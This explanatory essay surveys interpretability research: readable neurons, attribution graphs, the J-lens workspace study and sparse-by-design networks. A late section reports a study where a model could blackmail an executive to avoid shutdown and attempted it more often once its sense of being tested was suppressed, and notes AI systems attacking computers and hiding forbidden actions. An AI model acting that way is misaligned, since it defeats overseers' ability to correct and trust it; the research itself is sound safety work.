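Cammarata and colleagues originally found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata then retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In smaller versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

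Cammarata cut one layer of the network from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. Superposition predicts that each of so few neurons should respond to unrelated features. Instead, 高 reports that all ten were interpretable and had broader jobs. One detected curves and rings that ten neurons had previously divided by angle. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically lead to superposition. But the layer mostly detected curves and similar shapes, which are easy to merge, whereas a language model has to represent facts that have much less in common.

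Results on one vision network may not apply to others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components of the activations give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons do. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture matters, and it is a reason not to assume that every network can be understood neuron by neuron.

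### Testing descriptions of neurons

A plausible description of a neuron is of little use if we can't use it to predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

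They first checked how many of the neurons mattered at any one time. For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In the earlier example, where ten times the computation reduces the loss by a tenth, a rise of that size would cancel out a little less than a doubling of computation. This is far less damage than Bushnaq estimated for sparse autoencoders, although the two experiments used different models and replaced different things.

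Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, one for each use of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated uses.

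AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in America" might do well. Passages about Utah would better test whether the description is precise.

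In the next, harder test, the judge model had to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these estimates. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. For example, if switching off a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and the best possible repair removes 8 of them, a score of 73% means that the estimates remove about 5.8. The remaining 27% could be fine detail that the description leaves out or cases that it gets wrong.

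The descriptions also helped the judge model write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most impressive result, because it took more than recognising familiar examples. But the test covers only the strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This justifies concentrating on the extremes, but it leaves weaker activations less well explained. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results may depend on which texts the researchers used.

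### What a neuron adds

Most labels describe the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the neuron's output. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its output may have a consistent meaning even if its inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

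One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the topics have little in common, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So knowledge can be spread over many neurons without each one mixing unrelated concepts.

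The 1% figure is about outputs, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a short description. Predicting when the "John" neuron will fire still requires knowing which people and programs called John it responds to. Such detail may be unavoidable for a model that stores so many facts. Lillicrap and Kording made the same argument about balloons.

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still be common elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the crowded residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would cause too much interference.

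### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reported how many of the strongest neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number rose with model size in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts).

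| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The limit is somewhat stricter for large models because they start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute rise. That might explain part of the twentyfold increase, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Anyone who wants to know everything a model does with a single token has more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is just as clear.

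The headline figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% by ranking all the neurons together, with the same limit on the loss.

Routing may also make neurons look more specialised. A neuron that responds to capital cities in general will look like a Paris neuron if it only receives text about France. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where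 routing depends much less on the token's identity.

The neurons' narrow jobs are still real, since a neuron that only receives text about France does act as a Paris neuron in practice. But the description of its job depends on the router, so a complete account of the model has to explain the router too.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job with related offshoots or as several jobs. An automated tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. Such mistakes make neurons' jobs seem less clear than they are, while defining "related" broadly makes them seem clearer.

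*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, has a coherent effect but fires on an odd collection of inputs.

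The paper argues that only two of these matter for having a single meaning: the unit should correspond to one causally relevant variable, and dividing it further should not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, whether the Titanic neuron has one job depends on what researchers want to explain. Separating the Titanic from other voyages may be necessary for explaining how a model answers questions about shipwrecks but unnecessary for explaining how it recognises historical topics. The recent studies are more persuasive where they predict or change a neuron's effect, because counting its jobs depends more on how researchers divide up concepts.

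The old and new percentages are also not directly comparable, because the 2023 figures came from earlier models, weaker tools and different scoring rules. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixture-of-experts layers may have made newer models sparser. The improvement since 2023 therefore probably comes from changes in both the models and the methods used to study them.

### Neurons as detectors

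One practical test of whether a neuron has a clear job is whether someone can use it without first training another network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text, based on what made the neurons fire and what they added to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

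The comparison is informative because the classifiers had a large advantage. They could learn from examples of exactly what the researchers wanted to detect, while the neurons developed during the model's training. People also defined harmfulness for their own purposes, so the model may have no neuron that matches it. A trained classifier is still the better choice for a company that already has good labelled data, but neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to label.

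Neurons can be useful without being perfect units of explanation. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. They also used neurons to steer models, and this worked about as well as trained methods.

### A long list of short descriptions

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear job, the model as a whole may not have a short description. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons (286,000 is 21.5% of the total). Describing both poles of every neuron, at only ten words per pole, would take about 27 million words, or 300 novels of 90,000 words each. This list would be much shorter than a list of the model's 27 billion parameters, and a computer could search it easily, but nobody could keep it all in mind.

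The list would also leave out how the neurons work together, just as a list of the microprocessor's transistors would. When Arora and colleagues added connections to their circuits for subject-verb agreement, they started with the 1,000 most important neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The Dallas example is readable largely because they selected 23 of its 257 neurons.

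Some of those connections may not be useful. In the toy case, suppose one neuron writes feature a to the residual stream and a later neuron reads feature b. The overlap between the two directions creates a connection of −0.5 between the neurons, even if the features are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights can make a wiring diagram misleading even when every unit is labelled accurately.

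Readable neurons let researchers investigate a particular answer without first training a sparse autoencoder, and the causal tests suggest that many of the labels are meaningful. But to get a short description of the whole model, researchers would also have to group the neurons and discard connections that don't matter. Turner and colleagues are trying to identify those connections by measuring how much each one affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions. So far, they have done this in a transformer with a single layer.

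## Can a whole model's computation be summarised?

A model uses only some of its neurons on any one prompt, and only some of those affect the answer, so an explanation of one answer can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have worked on explanations of single answers. They have also looked for a small set of variables that many of a model's computations share, which could summarise more of its behaviour at once.

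### A more readable copy of the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. To make them, the researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only rewrites activations the model has already computed, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the computation itself.

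Each feature in the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, the features there and the predicted MLP output are

f₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃), and ŷ₃ = D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + D₃f₃,

where E and D are matrices that training adjusts, and JumpReLU is a ReLU that also turns small positive values into zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

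When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out any that the original model got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The repaired copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This is no evidence that the two work in the same way, since the researchers supplied the missing amounts themselves. The repaired copy is useful because one feature's direct influence on another can be calculated by multiplication. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5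 to a later feature contributes 2 to the later feature's total. The graph's edges are these contributions.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or the prompt rather than from error nodes. For one prompt that called for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70 and one with 27 had 0.58. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

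### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features that favour "Austin". Another route goes directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine a two-step inference with a memorised association.

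The graph describes the copy, so the researchers had to test this account on the original model. They replaced the activations of the Texas features with those of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later found much the same groups among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The same intermediate step therefore appeared in two models, once in features and once in neurons, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

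Other graphs show procedures that a person might not have guessed. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Later features combine these results to get 95, which is quite different from adding each column and carrying.

The researchers then reversed the features for "ends in 6", and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value.

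### What the graphs leave out

According to the companion paper, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even the successful accounts simplify a graph that captures only part of the computation.

Many failures come from fixing the attention patterns. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in the question without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

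Error nodes can also hide the computation. In one case, someone scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. Adding features reduces the error, but it can make it harder to see what different prompts have in common.

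They also checked how well the graphs predict interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the model. One layer after a change, the copy and the model responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about particular steps, but they are a poor substitute for the model for predicting the effects of a change many layers later.

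An attribution graph covers one prompt, so the next step is a single wiring diagram for all prompts. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, but many of the strongest weights link features that are never active together, so those weights never affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by counting a connection more heavily when its two features are often active together. This made the diagram more readable but misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive. They had more success with only the features active in two-digit addition, where most of the connections made sense.

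### One curve in place of many features

Sometimes a group of features has a simpler description than a list of its members. In October 2025, Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters the line already contains. If lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line.

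Many sparse features together represent the count, each active over its own range. Describing them one at a time produces a long list, but the activations for successive counts lie along a single curve in a space of a few dimensions, so position on the curve can replace the list. Attention heads in effect rotate this curve to compare the current count with the line width and so determine how much room is left on the line.

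This resembles the fruit fly's heading ring, where one angle summarises the activity of many neurons. In both cases the variable has a natural order, and neighbouring values have similar effects. Facts such as state capitals have no such order, so there is less reason to expect a curve to summarise them.

### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers proposed a much broader summary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a small shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. The theory is an account of conscious access, but the researchers test only how the information functions and take no position on whether models have experiences.

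Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's stream changes when someone slightly changes a number at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ the same as t or later,

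where h(t) is the stream at the chosen layer for token t, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the last layer for token t′. Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the model's usual step for turning the final stream into word scores, gives a ranked list of words.

Averaging across prompts separates directions that generally raise a word's score from those whose effect depends on the context. Suppose a small step in one direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts, while a step in another direction changes it by 3, −3 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "spider".

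Each token in the vocabulary gets one such direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so these directions can describe any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built from only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active above chance. These active directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

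The J-space is easy to read partly because the researchers defined it so that every direction has a word attached. The more interesting question is whether the model's computations depend on it.

### Five tests of the workspace

The researchers tested five properties that global workspace theory associates with the workspace, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test the first, whether the model can report what the J-space contains, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the J-lens list just before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

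They also split the model's overall representation of each concept into a J-space part, with only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5%. This is better evidence than the soccer example because it shows that a small part of the representation has most of the effect on what the model reports.

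A second set of experiments tested whether instructions can change what the lens shows. Researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In other tests, a concept appeared most often when researchers told the model to think about it, less often when they told the model to ignore it, and least often when they didn't mention it.

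To test whether the model reasons with these contents, the researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the researchers used another method to find the intermediate concept, swapping the part of it inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the part outside changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change from reaching the J-space, so much of the outside part's apparent effect also passed through the J-space.

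The researchers then tested whether different computations use the same variable. In one example, they replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked for the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to match China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model works with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for those numbers do not match the number words. These results are good evidence that many computations share some variables, but a complete causal abstraction would need a much higher success rate.

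The last property is selectivity, meaning routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence does not show that the model is using it.

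The line-breaking task gave a clearer separation. When the model was just continuing the text, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts there had no effect on where the line ended. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the count appeared, and changing it changed the answer. The curve from the earlier study may therefore describe how the model breaks lines, while the J-space describes how it answers questions about their length.

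### Removing the J-space

The researchers tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its reasoning more than its ability to say the answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and pick out answers from a passage nearly as well as before. It still wrote fluently, and its predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions. But its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

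On mathematics problems, removing the J-space harmed the model's performance much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. The J-space may contribute by holding intermediate results, which the model can apparently replace in part by writing them down.

The boundary between the two kinds of task is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. In the experiment, however, the model did well on multiple-choice trivia questions but badly on open ones. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. This would make the claim about automatic tasks true by definition, so it is more informative to predict beforehand which tasks the model can still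 do without the J-space.

A summary based on the J-space also leaves out most of the mechanism. It may show that the model represented "spider" and then "8", but not how the model retrieved the number of legs. The J-space is like the notes that people in an office pass to each other. Reading the notes can reveal a lot about what the office is doing, and altering them can change its decisions, but much of the work people do at their desks may never appear in a note.

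The number 25 is also not a count of the ideas the model can hold. In one test, the model read a list of unrelated words, and only about six were in the J-space at any point, across all the middle layers. When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The model was probably representing the category through many of its members.

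The lens itself is also imperfect. It has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. Some positions also contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, which suggests that the original lens missed some of them.

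### How far the comparison with the brain goes

A workspace should make its contents widely available, and the model's weights seem to do this for the J-space. In the middle layers, MLP layers amplified J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, but barely amplified the outputs of individual neurons. The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-space contents from one token to another. The model then reported an inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, but its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when randomly chosen heads were switched off.

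Another similarity concerns ambiguous input. In the neuronal version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden amplification of one interpretation. The researchers looked for something similar by blending the input vectors of two countries and placing the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

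The brain and a transformer still have very different architectures. In the brain, signals travel in loops between the workspace and the specialised processes, which help sustain the workspace's contents. A transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, so a later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one. The researchers also found no clearly separate specialised processes competing to enter the J-space, and they are unsure whether the abrupt switching is the same as ignition.

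If the specialised processes were well separated, researchers could describe the model simply by studying each process by itself and using the workspace to explain how they work together. The experiments support the existence of shared variables, but they do not show that the rest of the model divides into modules.

### The case against compression

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers are wrong to expect a complete mechanistic account. They say that complex systems often depend on many weak interactions and cannot be reduced to a few understandable parts. They doubt that anyone could compress a large model, which may take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to methods that seemed promising but disappointed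 after years of effort. They recommend working from the top down, by studying how whole patterns of activity relate to behaviour.

A 300-page book contains about half a megabyte of text, so a book describing a terabyte model would be about two million times smaller than the model. But the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the length of a description. Some connections are interference that an explanation should leave out, and other weights may be redundant. A user may also accept some error in exchange for a shorter description.

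As Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example showed, a system has to store unrelated facts one by one. No short book could therefore let someone work out everything the model will say, but it may still be possible to write a short account of how the model retrieves and combines facts, together with a long reference list that a computer can search. Whether that counts as understanding the whole model depends on whether a person has to know the list or only be able to look things up in it.

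Christopher Potts replies more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Potts accepts that current approaches may fail but expects researchers to find better ones. The comparison with biology is a good reason to keep trying, but a weaker reason to expect a short summary, because full access to a network makes experiments easier without making the network simpler.

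Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 looked tangled because of flaws in its architecture, that weak tools made the tangle look worse, and that the outlook is much better now that researchers can study neurons directly. This partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from past failures, since some of those failures had fixable causes. It does less to answer the argument from size, because a large model would still have a great many neurons even if each one were perfectly clear.

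The J-space partly supports both sides. It is a fairly compact description that reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers found it by looking at broad effects on what the model says, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. But the tests that made it convincing were precise interventions on the model's internal activations, so studying mechanisms and working from the top down may be less opposed than their essay suggests.

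### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda, the goal was more modest. Wiblin suggests in his introduction that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful, as long as other safety techniques fill the gaps.

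In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team now chooses problems where it has an advantage over other researchers, and judges progress by results on practical tests. The change came after disappointment with one method, sparse autoencoders, for which the team had reported negative results on practical tasks earlier that year.

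In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's later research on the J-space includes a similar experiment. In a fictional scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it often wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The researchers learned something important about the model's good behaviour on the test without needing a full account of how the model works.

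One objection to the pragmatic approach, raised in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work were almost impossible to predict beforehand. A rule that research must produce practical benefits within ten years might have excluded that work, and the same could be true of basic research on neural networks. But this argument applies to almost any basic research, so it gives little help in deciding how much of a laboratory's effort should go to reverse-engineering.

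Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also started research that describes models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

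Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out quickly what led to such behaviour, and a timely partial explanation may be more useful than a complete one years later.

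These are good reasons to change what a team works on, but they are not evidence that full understanding is impossible. A laboratory that needs results within 18 months would postpone a twenty-year project even if it were certain to succeed. The low success rate of attribution graphs is more relevant to whether full understanding is possible, although many of the failures come from known gaps in the method, such as its treatment of attention. If researchers fixed those gaps and still could not find short explanations for most answers, there would be a much stronger case that the models themselves cannot be summarised.

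## Can networks be built to be easy to describe?

Ordinary training rewards correct answers, so whether the finished network has a short description is partly luck. Engineers can change the design or the training to favour networks that are easier to describe. Some have copied features of the brain, while others have removed most of the connections or trained the network to use concepts they chose. These changes are worthwhile only if the readable parts actually produce the network's answers and performance doesn't drop too much.

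### Charging for distance

An ordinary layer of neurons has no geometry. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, neither the output nor the usual penalties on large weights change, so training has no reason to put neurons that work together side by side. In a brain, longer connections use more space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave artificial networks a similar cost, as Clune and colleagues had done with tiny evolved networks. They call the method brain-inspired modular training. It places the neurons of each layer along a line and minimises

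total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over connections of d|w|),

where w is a connection's weight and d its length (there is also a small charge for biases). The length is

d = A|x − x′| + y,

where x and x′ are the two neurons' positions along their lines and y is the gap between layers. With A = 2 and y = 0.5, a weight of 0.3 costs 0.15 if one neuron is directly above the other, and 0.63 if they are 0.8 apart. If A is zero, all these connections have the same length and the penalty favours only sparse wiring.

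Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so it can leave a useful neuron far from the neurons it connects to. Every 200 steps or so, the method tries swapping the most strongly connected neurons with others in their layer, which does not affect what the network computes, and keeps any swap that shortens the wiring.

The trained networks were simple enough to draw. A network trained to compute two formulas that shared no inputs split into two separate parts. Another, trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), had a layer with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the root.

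A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three visible modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think all three modules work on the same answer and in effect vote on it. Someone who saw only the wiring might have guessed that each module did a different step.

The penalty lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the square-root formula, it raised the error about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, though the error was still small. These are toy problems, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the method works at larger scales.

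### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks sparse without giving neurons positions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

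Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. Gao notes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is also a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, the unhelpful connections that clutter an ordinary model's wiring diagram.

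Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, because performance fell sharply when they disabled the circuits and left the rest of the model intact.

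One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current token, where its sign makes the model favour the matching mark.

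The quotation circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine the circuit uses, so someone might be able to find it without knowing the task beforehand. Ordinary models can be fairly sparse too. Arora and colleagues controlled a model's choice of verb with about 100 MLP neurons. The quotation circuit uses only two such neurons, but the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

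Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly treat the list as nested. Two among 40 tokens would give 0.05, so the model would probably mistake the longer nested list for a flat one.

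Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

### Reading single weights

Even a sparse model has far too many weights to examine by hand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this examination. They switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where in the text the sparse model's predictions changed. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied.

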